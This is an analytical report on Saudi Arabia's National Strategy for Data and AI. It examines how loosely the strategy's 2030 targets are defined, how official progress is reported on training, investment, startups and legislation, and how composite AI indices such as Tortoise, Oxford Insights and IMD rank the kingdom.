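# Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI and its 2030 targets

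## What the strategy says and what it promises by 2030

Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI) is a government plan to make the kingdom one of the world's leading countries in artificial intelligence. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the state body that wrote the plan and oversees it, launched it in October 2020 with targets for 2030. The best-known targets are to rank among the top 15 countries in AI and to have about $20 billion of investment and 20,000 specialists and experts. The plan is part of Vision 2030, the programme that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman began in 2016 to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil.

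### SDAIA and the launch

SDAIA was just over a year old when it published the strategy. *Saudi Arabia’s king approves national artificial intelligence strategy* (Stone, 2020) dates its creation to August 2019 and its formal start to March 2020. According to Access Partnership's *Introducing Saudi Arabia’s National Strategy for Data and AI*, no central government body had a clear royal mandate for data and AI before SDAIA. The crown prince chairs the authority. The strategy document, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), lists this direct link to the country's leadership among the kingdom's advantages.

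SDAIA had three units in 2020. The National Information Center hosts government data and runs Estishraf, a service that analyses the data for government leaders. The National Data Management Office writes data standards and rules and pushes public bodies to comply with them. The National Center for AI is responsible for carrying out the AI strategy, coordinating research and building AI systems. Six days after the launch, the advisory firm Albright Stonebridge Group observed in *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence (NSDAI)* (2020) that SDAIA had given no further detail about the Information Center's mandate to host all government data. The firm also thought that the Data Management Office's enforcement role might grow.

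King Salman approved the strategy on 17 July 2020, according to Global Trade Alert's *Saudi Arabia*, an entry in a database of trade measures. The public launch followed on 21 October, the opening day of the first Global AI Summit. SDAIA organised the summit with the secretariat of Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Outlines Strategy to Become Global Leader in AI by 2030* (2020). The summit was nominally in Riyadh but took place online. Sharma's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* reports that the organisers had planned it for March and postponed it because of Covid-19.

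### Six dimensions and fifteen streams

The 32-page published text is subtitled "Strategy Narrative" and lists its targets under "Key highlights from the strategy", so the government may have a fuller, unpublished version. SDAIA organizes the plan into six dimensions and divides the work among 15 streams of initiatives.

| Dimension | Aim | Streams |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | A global hub for data and AI | Global data and AI agenda |
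| Skills | A steady local supply of talent | Basic literacy; specialists; experts |
| Policies and regulations | Welcoming laws for companies and talent | Regulatory framework; incentives for companies; incentives for foreign talent |
| Investment | Stable funding for promising projects | Investment funds; support for investors |
| Research and innovation | Stronger research institutions | Excellence in research and development; test beds in new cities |
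| Ecosystem | Wide adoption of data and AI | Sector strategies; shared platforms; smart cities; data officers in government |

SDAIA set out how it would pursue some of these streams. For investment, it planned a fund that would share risk with investors or top up their returns, and a service to help them screen projects and draw up business plans. For skills, it planned AI courses from kindergarten to university and a certification scheme for professionals. Researchers could test AI systems and the rules for them in new cities such as NEOM, which the government was planning as a smart city. SDAIA's most exact commitment is to make government data "open by default", meaning that public bodies publish all of it unless publication would harm security, data protection or privacy.

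The strategy prioritises five sectors: education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility. SDAIA says it chose them based on Vision 2030 plans, budget and GDP reports, and published studies of AI. The strategy describes the purpose of AI in each sector in one sentence. For example, AI should bring teaching closer to labour market needs in education, and improve traffic safety and help build a regional hub in mobility. The sector plans were still to come, and Albright Stonebridge Group judged that the document gave only a broad indication of the kingdom's approach.

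### A roadmap that ends in 2025

SDAIA spread its ambitions over three periods. Until 2025, the kingdom would apply data and AI to the national priorities of Vision 2030. By 2030, it would have the foundations of a competitive advantage in a few niche fields. After 2030, it would compete as a leading economy that uses and exports data and AI. SDAIA foresaw a new strategy for that last period.

In the launch press release, *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, the Global AI Summit's organisers promised that the kingdom would be "one of the leading AI and data-driven economies by 2030", but the strategy document places something very close to that status after 2030.

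The detailed roadmap is shorter than either timetable and ends in 2025, five years before the targets fall due. In its four phases, SDAIA would formulate the strategy in 2020, test initiatives in 2021, add more in 2022 and 2023, and speed up execution across the country in 2024 and 2025. Open data is a partial exception, since the plan calls for selected ministries to publish their first datasets by 2025 and for the whole government to follow from then on. SDAIA set no interim values for 2025, so readers can't use the document to judge at the halfway point whether the kingdom is on course.

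### The nine published targets

The targets fill a single page. In introducing them, SDAIA promises to track progress through "a wide range of KPIs" (key performance indicators), but it does not publish them. The table lists each target and shows whether the document gives a starting value, a definition and a named measure.

| Target for 2030 | Baseline | Definition | Named measure |
|---|---|---|---|
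| About 40% of the workforce trained in basic data and AI literacy | No | Partial: describes the workers, not the training | No |
| About 15,000 local specialists in the workforce | No | Partial: graduates in the field | No |
| About 5,000 experts | No | Partial: specialists committed to innovation | No |
| Top 10 in an open data index | No | Partial: explains open data, not the ranking | No, the index has no name |
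| "High maturity" of legislation | No | No | No |
| About SAR 30bn of cumulative foreign direct investment | No | Partial: no boundary for "data and AI" | No |
| About SAR 45bn of cumulative local investment | No | Partial: public and private money both count | No |
| Top 20 in peer-reviewed data and AI publications | No | Partial: no rule for counting papers | No |
| About 300 data and AI startups | No | No | No |

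None of the nine targets has a baseline or a named measure. Anyone testing them has to choose a data source first, and for several targets that choice may determine whether the target appears to have been met.

Two of the headline figures are sums of lines in this table. The 20,000 specialists and experts are the 15,000 and the 5,000 together. The $20 billion is the two investment targets together, converted at the riyal's fixed rate of 3.75 to the dollar:

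- foreign: SAR 30bn ÷ 3.75 = $8bn
- local: SAR 45bn ÷ 3.75 = $12bn
- total: SAR 75bn ÷ 3.75 = $20bn

Wamda (2020) reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, presented the total at the summit as a goal for foreign and local funding combined. SDAIA counts government money as domestic investment, so the state itself could supply up to three fifths of the $20 billion. SDAIA does not specify in the document whether an investment counts when it is announced, when a contract binds the investor, or only when the money is paid out, nor does it give the year from which the cumulative sum runs. The Arabic version, SDAIA's *الاستراتيجية الوطنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2020), omits the word "cumulative".

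The headline figure of 20,000 people adds 15,000 specialists to 5,000 experts, but the two groups may overlap. SDAIA defines experts as "specialists committed to innovation activities", so on a strict reading the 5,000 could be part of the 15,000. Sources also differ on whether the target counts people trained or people employed. The English document calls for 15,000 local specialists "in workforce", whereas Sharma and Wamda both reported a plan to train 20,000 people. A graduate who emigrates or takes up other work would count only towards the training target. The official tally in Okaz (2026), about 14,500 specialists and experts by June 2026, covers people who have benefited from SDAIA's training programmes.

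It is unclear which workforce the literacy target is measured against. SDAIA sets the target at 40% of the "total workforce" in its list of targets, but at 40% of the "national workforce" in its description of the matching stream. These are very different numbers of people because Saudi Arabia has millions of foreign workers.

Two more targets are worded differently in English and Arabic. The English text's "high maturity" of legislation sets a level for the kingdom to reach, but the Arabic calls for great progress, measured from a starting point that nobody recorded. A country could make great progress and still fall short of maturity. For startups, the English document gives only the number 300, while the Arabic speaks of stimulating about that many. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Alghamdi promised to create more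 than 300, while Wamda gives the figure as 300 active startups. A count of companies founded since 2020 would include those that have since closed, while a count of active companies would include those that already existed when the strategy came out.

### The missing top-15 target

The most prominent promise, to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, is in neither the English nor the Arabic document. Alghamdi announced it at the summit, and Argaam reports it alongside the targets of a top-10 place in open data and a top-20 place in research papers, both of which are in the document. A long version of the launch release, published by CXO Insight ME, lists the top-15 aim under "Ambition", the only dimension for which the document has no target. The shorter release from the summit's organisers omits it.

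The aim of a top-15 place in AI is official. Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* (2025), an entry in a Saudi encyclopedia, lists it among the strategy's goals for 2030. However, SDAIA named no index for measuring it in the document, and the accounts in Argaam, Sharma and CXO Insight ME name none either. Countries have no single agreed rank in AI. They are ranked by composite indices, which weight many indicators and combine them into one score, so a country strong in government planning but weak in research can rank high in one index and low in another. The state broadcaster's report that the kingdom ranked first, Saudia TV's *المملكة تحقق المرتبة الأولى عالميًا في مؤشر الاستراتيجية الحكومية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, concerns an index of government AI strategies. Its criteria include having a dedicated strategy and setting national targets, so by that measure publishing the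 NSDAI was itself a step towards the top 15.

Stone reported in August 2020 that SDAIA would work towards 66 goals, which Saudipedia describes as depending directly or indirectly on data and AI. The strategy's public document does not list them.

### Changes since 2020

The largest addition to the original design is HUMAIN, an AI company launched in May 2025 and owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. According to Vanderbilt's *Saudi AI strategy*, an analysis on an unofficial website, SDAIA sets the rules for data and AI, while HUMAIN builds data centres, cloud services, AI models and chips commercially. In a February 2026 speech reported by Okaz (2026), Alghamdi also linked HUMAIN to data centres, saying that the kingdom was stepping up its investment in them through the company.

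The 2020 strategy did not plan for a company like HUMAIN. SDAIA expected at the time to offer shared AI platforms through partnerships with major firms. None of the nine targets concerns computing power, so HUMAIN's data centres can contribute directly to them only through the investment totals. SDAIA's definition of local investment includes government money, so spending by HUMAIN, which PIF owns, would presumably count.

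In that speech, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Alghamdi described a comprehensive strategy with three pillars: people, a national AI ecosystem, and governance. InDiplomacy (2026), summarising the Saudi Press Agency, presented these as the pillars of "the national AI strategy". Investment and research, which were separate dimensions in 2020, were not separate pillars, so the strategy itself may have changed.

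This looks like a shorter presentation of the policy for a foreign audience, with no sign of a formal revision. On 10 March 2026, less than three weeks after the speech, the Saudi cabinet designated 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence. The official text on that decision, in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030*, still lists the NSDAI's six original pillars. Newer measures have supplemented the strategy without replacing it. The law firm Gowling WLG describes SDAIA's AI risk management framework as supporting the existing strategy. In June 2026, SDAIA sought comment on a draft "AI First" policy for public bodies, according to Akhbaar 24's *توجيه الجهات الحكومية باعتماد سياسة "الذكاء الاصطناعي أولاً*.

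The 2030 targets also appear to stand. Saudipedia's October 2025 entry repeats the 40%, the 20,000 specialists and experts, the SAR 75bn, the 300 startups and the ranking aims, all unchanged from 2020. The entry predates the three-pillar speech by four months, so the targets could have changed since, but neither the reports of the speech nor the text on the Year of AI gives a new figure for any of them.

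## What the Saudi government reports about its own progress

Most of the evidence on the kingdom's progress in skills, startups and legislation comes from the government itself. SDAIA and several ministries often publish figures, but these rarely measure exactly what the 2020 targets describe.

### Basic AI literacy

The government's main effort to reach its literacy target of about 40% of the workforce is SAMAI ("One Million Saudis in AI"), a free online course. Saudi Gazette (2025) dates its launch to September 2024. SDAIA runs it with the education and human resources ministries. According to Arab News' *More than 1 million Saudis trained in AI via SAMAI initiative* (2025), the course starts with the origins of AI, goes on to its everyday uses, workplace effects and possible future, and also covers ethics and practical tools. Okaz reports that the course is in Arabic and open to citizens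 of all ages, and that SDAIA gives a certificate to those who complete the training hours.

Neither Arab News nor the Saudi Ministry of Education's official announcement, *A National Celebration*, gives the number of hours, which matters because a certificate for an afternoon's viewing means less than one for a month of exercises.

The ministry announced in November 2025 that SAMAI had trained and certified more than one million citizens. The same announcement later refers to more than one million citizens "registering", which is a weaker claim. Arab News reported more than 1.2 million participants that month and said SAMAI had met its three-year target in under a year. A year later, SDAIA's study "The State of AI in the Kingdom" put the first edition's beneficiaries at more than 1.2 million up to July 2026. If "participants" and "beneficiaries" are the same people, the total hardly changed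 in eight months, but if beneficiaries are those who finished, about 200,000 more people completed the course in that time.

The ministry counted 70% of participants as employed and 30% as students. If that split still holds, about 840,000 of the 1.2 million are employed. In 2024, about 17 million people worked in Saudi Arabia, including about 4 million citizens. The table uses these round numbers to test the target against both the total workforce and the citizen workforce.

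| Workforce | Approximate size | 40% of it | Employed SAMAI trainees as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 17 million | 6.8 million | 5% |
| Saudi citizens | 4 million | 1.6 million | 21% |

SAMAI falls well short of the target on either reading, although workers who learned about AI at university or from an employer could also count towards it. The reading based on all workers is an unrealistic goal for a course aimed at citizens, because even if every employed Saudi completed it, they would make up only about 24% of all workers.

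SDAIA reports 1,563,983 beneficiaries across all its training programmes. Dividing that by 4 million would give a much better result, 39%, but the total includes students and may count people twice if they took two courses. In Saudi Gazette, SDAIA's spokesman equated one million trainees with 9% of the working-age population, which implies a different base of about 11 million people, many of them outside the workforce.

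The second phase of SAMAI, which SDAIA launched in 2026 with 11 ministries, fits the target better because it is for government employees. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches SAMAI 2 workforce AI initiative* puts the number of public-sector employees at about 1.2 million. Training all of them would reach the equivalent of 30% of the citizen workforce, though some have presumably taken the first course already.

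### Specialists and experts

SDAIA counts specialists and experts separately from SAMAI's trainees. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI* puts the number of specialists and experts at 14,495 in June 2026, or 72% of the 20,000 promised for 2030. If the count began at zero when the strategy came out in October 2020, it has grown by about 2,500 a year on average and at that rate would reach 20,000 during 2028.

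The kingdom is ahead of schedule on this count, which covers people trained rather than employed. SDAIA counts specialists and experts together, so the separate targets of 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts can't be checked.

The categories have also changed. The Vision 2030 report for 2024, as summarised in Middle East AI News' *SDAIA trains 779,000 in data & AI skills*, counted 779,000 trained citizens, including 260 "scientists" and 80 government leaders. By June 2026 the total had doubled and the number of leaders had risen to 278, but 14,495 "specialists and experts" had replaced the "scientists" category. The two categories clearly cover different groups, so the 260 and the 14,495 do not form a trend.

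Other official counts are far larger. In its November 2026 study, SDAIA reports that more than 69,300 people graduated in computer science, information technology and related subjects between 2021 and 2025. The strategy defines specialists as graduates in the field, so if "the field" includes general computing, the universities produced more than four times the target of 15,000. In 2026 the communications minister gave an even larger figure of more than 406,000 technology professionals, up from 150,000, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT). That group includes people whose work has nothing to do with AI.

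SDAIA offers more advanced data and AI training at the SDAIA Academy, together with foreign partners. Okaz also reports a national framework of occupational standards and 40 new academic programmes at 14 universities. The framework could define who qualifies as a specialist, which the 2020 document does not do.

### Investment

The investment target is SAR 75bn ($20bn), including SAR 30bn from abroad. Oxford Business Group, a research and publishing firm, repeats the target in its survey of the Saudi technology sector but does not say how much has been invested so far. Investment is one of the seven pillars of SDAIA's November 2026 study. Okaz's summary of the study gives figures for data centres, datasets, research and government use of AI, but no amount for investment.

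The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the Saudi government planned an AI fund of about $40bn and was discussing a partnership with the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These were only reported talks, and the government had not formally announced or committed the money. PIF launched HUMAIN fourteen months later, and it is unclear whether any money intended for the fund went to the company.

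In May 2025, HUMAIN and the American chipmaker AMD announced that they would invest up to $10bn over five years in computing capacity. The partners can spend less than that. In February 2025, officials at LEAP, an annual technology fair in Riyadh, announced $14.9bn of AI investments. Sums announced at a fair typically combine signed contracts with memoranda of understanding, which do not commit anyone to pay.

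The state's Hexagon data centre in Riyadh is closer to real spending. Oxford Business Group puts its cost at $2.7bn and reports that construction began on 1 January 2026. The government has therefore committed money and spent some of it, but most of the spending is probably still to come. SDAIA lists Hexagon's capacity of up to 480 megawatts among the kingdom's infrastructure achievements. According to MCIT, the minister put the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres at just over 440 megawatts in 2026, so 480 megawatts must be Hexagon's capacity once it is finished.

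A confirmed total above $20bn would not by itself show that the kingdom had met the target, which consists of $12bn of local investment and $8bn of foreign investment. If PIF spent $40bn on Saudi data centres, it would exceed the local target but add nothing towards the foreign one. PIF's investments in AI companies abroad would presumably count towards neither. Adding up announcements also risks counting the same project twice, once when a company announces it and again when officials include it in a fair's total.

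The investment total also depends heavily on whether data centres count as AI, since they account for so much of the money. Oxford Business Group cites three estimates of the size of the Saudi AI market: $1.2bn and $2.3bn for 2025, and $6.8bn for 2024. It attributes such differences partly to whether the estimate includes cloud infrastructure and data centres.

### Startups

The strategy aims for about 300 data and AI startups. The newest official figure, from the Ministry of Commerce, is a 31% increase in commercial registrations in AI by the end of September 2026, as reported in *Saudi Arabia’s AI business registrations surge 31% as digital economy expands* (Jambi, 2026). Active registrations in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and video games together grew by 29%.

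A growth rate cannot show whether the kingdom has more than 300 AI startups. Registrations are also a poor measure of startups, because an established company can register a new line of business and a founder can register a company that never sells anything. Official registrations could therefore be well above 300 even if fewer than 300 AI startups were operating.

SDAIA publishes narrower figures. Al Amir reports in *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally in AI growth, first in Arab world* that SDAIA has given national companies more than 50 certificates for ethical AI. It also supports startups through a generative AI accelerator called Gaia and a package that lets them verify customers' data digitally. The certificates suggest that at least a few dozen Saudi companies are building AI products, but SDAIA does not limit the certificates to startups.

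### Laws and rules

The target for legislation is "high maturity", but SDAIA has published no scale for measuring it. The best available evidence is a list of what the government has adopted or drafted.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Issued 2021, amended 2023, fully enforceable since September 2024 | Binding law |
| AI ethics principles | 2022 | Guidance |
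| Global AI Hub Law | April 2025 | Draft for consultation |
| "AI First" policy for public bodies | June 2026 | Draft for consultation |
| AI adoption guide for technology companies | July 2026 | Guidance |

The data protection law is the only one of these that carries penalties, and it covers personal data in general. The draft hub law would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under the laws of their own countries, an arrangement often called a "data embassy". The draft law is meant to attract foreign customers, so it would serve the investment target as much as the legislative one.

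SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, says work on the ethics principles began in 2021 and presents the kingdom as one of the first countries to take AI governance seriously. The newest item on the list is also advisory. The telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, says its guide is non-binding and that companies remain responsible for obeying the relevant laws.

Whether this counts as high maturity depends on the standard used. A government can reasonably prefer guidance to binding rules while the technology is changing quickly, and companies may find such a country more welcoming, which was one of the strategy's aims. By a stricter standard, a mature legal system for AI would have binding rules on AI itself, which the measures in the table do not yet provide.

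### How the government tracks progress

Several state bodies measure the strategy's results. The annual Vision 2030 reports include some AI figures, such as the 779,000 trainees in the report for 2024. The National Center for Performance Measurement (Adaa) monitors how public bodies perform against their goals. SDAIA's own studies are the most detailed publications on AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Unveils 'State of AI in Saudi Arabia' Report* describes one from September 2024, which covered 2019 to 2023.

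The November 2026 study uses seven pillars: policies and regulations, investment, infrastructure, data, talent, research and innovation, and institutional readiness and adoption. These only partly match the strategy's six dimensions, and the reported results seldom correspond to the 2030 targets.

| Target for 2030 | Nearest figure in the study | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the workforce trained in basic literacy | 84% of the public know what AI is | Awareness is not training |
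| 15,000 specialists | 69,300 technical graduates, 2021–2025 | Covers computing in general |
| Top 10 in open data | 21,800 open datasets from 346 public and private bodies | A number, not a rank |
| Top 20 in publications | Average growth of 37.4% a year, 2021–2025 | A growth rate, not a rank |

SDAIA prefers to report growth rates, which make progress look clearer than it is. Growth of 37.4% a year would multiply the number of AI papers by about 3.6 over four years. But whether the kingdom enters the top 20 also depends on how many papers other countries produce, and it could still fall in the ranking if their output grew faster.

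SDAIA also assesses how government bodies use AI. It reports that 97% of them use or develop AI models and tools, and that 90% have an AI strategy and a common framework for measuring their projects. Fewer have practices for governing AI (77%) or formal procedures for complying with SDAIA's national principles (63%). Of the bodies that have adopted AI, 48% recorded efficiency gains of more than 10% in their internal operations.

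The 97% is the least informative of these numbers, since a ministry might qualify if only a few employees use a chatbot. The 63% is more informative because it means that more than a third of public bodies lack formal procedures for following the state's own principles, four years after SDAIA issued its ethics document. The efficiency figure would be the most valuable if it were reliable, but such gains are hard to establish unless somebody measured each body's performance before it adopted AI.

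SDAIA wrote the strategy, runs much of the training and publishes the main study of the results, so an outside audit would make the results much more credible. Neither Riyadh Daily's report of the 14,495 specialists and experts nor the Ministry of Education's announcement about SAMAI mentions an outside check. Some of the study's content comes from other sources. Joudah (2026), in *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development*, reports SDAIA's count of eight large language models built in the kingdom by 2025, five of them world-leading. SDAIA took the first figure from MCIT's annual report and the second from Stanford University's AI Index, so only the second has a source outside the government.

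### The case for the record and the criticism

SDAIA has a good case that it has moved quickly and at scale. It reached a million SAMAI trainees well before its own deadline, and its count of specialists and experts is nearly three quarters of the way to the target with more than four years left. Outside surveys also partly support its claim that public awareness is wide. Oxford Business Group cites a Deloitte survey from September 2025 in which only 20% of respondents in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were unfamiliar with AI tools. That is close to SDAIA's finding that 84% of the Saudi public know the concept.

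In September 2026, after that year's LEAP fair, the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) argued in *فجوة البيانات تعرقل تحويل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى واقع في المنشآت السعودية* that Saudi companies' data was not ready for systems like the robots and smart homes on display. It said that access to technology and finance is no longer necessarily the main obstacle, and that companies now have to prepare internally to run AI and extend its use. If this is right, the strategy's numerical targets partly address the wrong problem, because none of them measures whether companies' data is fit for use.

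According to Oxford Business Group, the General Authority for Statistics found that 27.6% of Saudi businesses used AI in 2024. The share was 52.8% in information and communications technology but only 20% in arts and entertainment, the lowest of any sector. Adoption has probably risen since then, but in 2024 most of the companies that are supposed to make the kingdom less dependent on oil did not yet use AI.

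## How composite AI indices rank the kingdom

Saudi Arabia ranked 14th in one composite AI index in 2024 and 15th in another in 2025, but 22nd in a third. The strategy aims for a top-15 rank without specifying an index, so whether the kingdom has met that target depends on the index used. Each rank also depends on how the publisher built the index.

### How indicators become a rank

The publisher of a composite index first chooses indicators, such as the number of AI papers, the capacity of data centres or the existence of a national strategy. These come in different units, so the publisher converts each to a common scale. One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

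scaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The publisher then multiplies each scaled value by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the countries by total score.

How an index scales its indicators matters as much as how it weights them. Suppose three governments promise to spend $40bn, $4bn and nothing on AI, and their scaled values are 100, 10 and 0. If the indicator has a weight of 10%, the first country gains ten points and the second gains one. The second country is only one place behind on this indicator, but it trails by nine points, which it may not be able to make up elsewhere. Publishers can shrink such gaps with a cap or a logarithmic scale.

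Indices can also use absolute totals, which favour large countries, or figures per head or per dollar of GDP, which favour small, rich ones. Tortoise Media, a British news company, used both in its Global AI Index. In the 2024 edition Saudi Arabia came 10th on absolute output but 24th relative to its population and economy, according to EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world*.

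Ranking high in an index of 195 countries is not much harder than in one of 70 if the extra 125 have little AI activity. But a short list can raise a country's rank if it leaves out strong competitors.

### The overall results

Besides Tortoise, three publishers outside Saudi Arabia rank the kingdom. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, scores governments. IMD, a Swiss business school, ranks economies on digital technology and, since 2026, on AI. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive ranking.

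| Index and edition | Question | Coverage | Saudi Arabia's overall rank | Top 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise 2023 | How much AI capacity does the country have? | 62 countries, over 100 indicators | 31st | No |
| Tortoise 2024 | The same | 83 countries, 122 indicators | 14th | Yes |
| Oxford Insights 2025, corrected | How far can the government harness AI to benefit the public? | 195 countries, 69 indicators | 15th | Yes |
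| IMD 2025 | How far does the country adopt digital technologies? | 69 economies, 61 indicators | 22nd | No |
| IMD 2026 | How ready is the country for digital technology and AI? | 70 economies, 88 indicators | 12th or lower | Unclear |
| Stanford 2025 | How active is the country's AI sector? | 36 countries, 42 indicators before the 2025 revision | No figure in the Saudi announcement | Unclear |

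### Tortoise and the promised $40bn

The kingdom's largest jump was in the Tortoise index, where it rose 17 places in a year. Tortoise added indicators and improved its data in 2024, which may have moved some ranks. The index also covered more countries, but this can't explain the rise, because adding countries can't improve the rank of one already on the list.

Joe White, who co-wrote the index, gave a simpler explanation in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy, makes major progress* (2024). He attributed the rise mainly to the $40bn that the Saudi government "said it would put into AI", an order of magnitude more than any other country. His co-author Serena Cesareo said it was "still unclear" what the government wanted to do with the money. Six months earlier, the New York Times had reported that a fund of the same size was under discussion. If Tortoise's figure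 came from that fund, the kingdom reached the top 15 mainly because of money that nobody had yet committed.

The results by category fit this account. Tortoise grouped its indicators into seven categories, and Saudi Arabia's ranks in 2024 were:

- government strategy: 1st
- commercial: 7th
- development: 26th
- infrastructure: 29th
- operating environment: 41st
- research: 42nd
- talent: 60th

The median of these ranks is 29 and the mean is just over 29, yet the kingdom came 14th overall. That gap of 15 places is large, even though some gap is normal because few countries do well in every category and an uneven record can still produce a high total. The likely reason is that Tortoise added up scores, which, unlike ranks, reflect how far apart countries are. A spending promise ten times larger than anyone else's can then outweigh several mediocre results.

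The United Arab Emirates had the opposite profile. It ranked 9th in development, 12th in research and 48th in talent, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*, and beat Saudi Arabia in infrastructure. It still came 20th overall, six places below Saudi Arabia. A reader who cares most about research and working products would reasonably rank the Emirates higher.

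Saudi Arabia had already led the government strategy category in 2023, when it was 31st overall. Al-Monitor describes the category as measuring the depth of national spending commitments and strategies. First place in the category was therefore not enough for a high overall rank, which seems to have depended on the size of the lead.

The 2024 edition predates HUMAIN and most of the kingdom's data centre projects, so it is mainly of historical interest. Some of the promised money has since gone into construction, which a newer edition could count as infrastructure.

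### Oxford Insights: 15th by a quarter of a point

The Government AI Readiness Index is the clearest support for the claim that the kingdom has reached the top 15. In the 2025 edition, written for Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored Saudi Arabia 71.57 out of 100, which placed it 15th of 195 countries and first in the Middle East and North Africa, just ahead of Israel.

Oxford Insights published the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 in December 2025 with incorrect scores and rankings, and replaced it in January 2026. The Saudi announcement came between the two versions. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st in MENA in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2025) reported that the kingdom placed first in the region, 7th in governance and 9th in public-sector adoption, but gave no overall rank. In the corrected table, the kingdom is 6th in governance and still 9th in public-sector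 adoption.

The published overall scores of Saudi Arabia, Estonia, India, Türkiye and Kazakhstan all fit a single set of pillar weights to two decimal places. The weights are not equal, since a plain average of the six pillars would give Saudi Arabia 74.77 instead of its published score. The next table uses the inferred weights to show where the kingdom's points come from.

| Pillar | Inferred weight | Saudi score | Saudi rank | Points contributed |
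|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.00 | joint 14th | 9.20 |
| Governance | 15% | 93.21 | 6th | 13.98 |
| Public-sector adoption | 15% | 88.62 | 9th | 13.29 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 62.93 | 22nd | 15.73 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 54.48 | 26th | 13.62 |
| Resilience | 10% | 57.39 | joint 47th | 5.74 |

The kingdom does best on its government's policies, rules and use of AI, all of which the government controls. It does less well on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, which covers skilled people, the maturity of the AI industry and the spread of AI through the economy. Its weakest pillar is resilience, which covers how well the government manages the social, economic and security risks of AI.

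These figures also make it possible to test how firm the 15th place is:

- With equal weights for all six pillars, Saudi Arabia stays 15th. Estonia overtakes it, but Japan falls behind.
- Without policy capacity, which covers national plans and the resources assigned to them, it drops to 18th, behind Austria, Switzerland and the Emirates.
- On infrastructure and development and diffusion alone, it comes 24th.

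The kingdom is also only a quarter of a point ahead of Israel, which ranks 16th with a score of 71.32 on the same weights. One improved indicator in Israel, or one correction by Oxford Insights, could put the kingdom outside the top 15.

Comparisons with earlier editions are unreliable because Oxford Insights changed what its index measures, from how ready a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public. The new measure brings in education, healthcare, the wider economy and protection from harm. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions, and it is hard to tell how much of such a rise is due to the new method.

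### IMD: high places on single indicators

IMD published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* on 11 November 2026. The next day, Arab News ran the Saudi Press Agency's account as *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026). The article says the kingdom ranked second for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks, and fourth both for carrying out its national AI strategy and for companies' adoption of AI. Al-Eqtisadiah adds that it also ranked second for how well companies protect sensitive data in their AI systems.

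The headlines concern single indicators, and the kingdom's overall rank is lower. Inside IT's *Schweiz fällt zurück bei Digitalisierung* (2026) lists the top ten, led by the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands, and Saudi Arabia is not among them. 戴's *2026年世界数码及AI排名出炉 香港三项指标摘全球第一* (2026) places Hong Kong 11th. The kingdom is therefore 12th at best, and it meets the top-15 aim on this index only if it ranked no lower than 15th.

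Saudi Arabia placed 22nd of 69 in the 2025 IMD digital competitiveness ranking, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia up 5 places in IMD digital competitiveness ranking*. Its ranks on the three factors were close together: 26th for knowledge, 23rd for technology and 19th for future readiness. Unlike in the Tortoise index, no single outstanding result lifted the kingdom's overall rank, which was near the middle of these three.

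Second place on one indicator adds little to such a ranking, because the 88 indicators have an average weight of slightly more than 1% each. *Global digital competitiveness*, a page on the Emirati government's portal, u.ae, explains that in the 2025 edition IMD weighted its nine groups of indicators equally, regardless of how many indicators each contained. An indicator in a small group therefore counted for more than one in a large group.

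At least some of the publicised results probably come from opinion surveys. IMD combines such surveys with hard data, and its general competitiveness ranking for 2026 used 92 survey questions and 172 statistics (IMD, 2026). It is hard to measure companies' awareness of cyber risks, or how well a government is carrying out its strategy, except by asking managers. A statistical office can count how many companies have adopted AI, but that figure could also come from a survey of executives. Survey answers are useful evidence of confidence among people who do business in the kingdom, but weaker evidence of performance, because managers in different countries may judge by different standards.

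Saudi Arabia rose from 17th to 13th in that general ranking. IMD attributes the rise to gains in trade, employment, business legislation and tax policy, so the placing is not an AI result.

IMD's new method, which uses five factors instead of three and adds indicators on AI, also prevents a direct comparison with the ranks in the 2025 report. Chiraprapa (2026) reports on the Thai news site ThaiPublica that IMD recalculated the earlier results to allow a comparison. Switzerland came first in the 2025 report and ninth in 2026, but Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) gives its previous rank as third, presumably the recalculated figure. If so, the change of method alone accounts for two of the eight places it lost. A future Saudi rank in the top 15 would need the same check before anyone called it a rise from 22nd.

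### The "top ten" and "fifth in growth" claims

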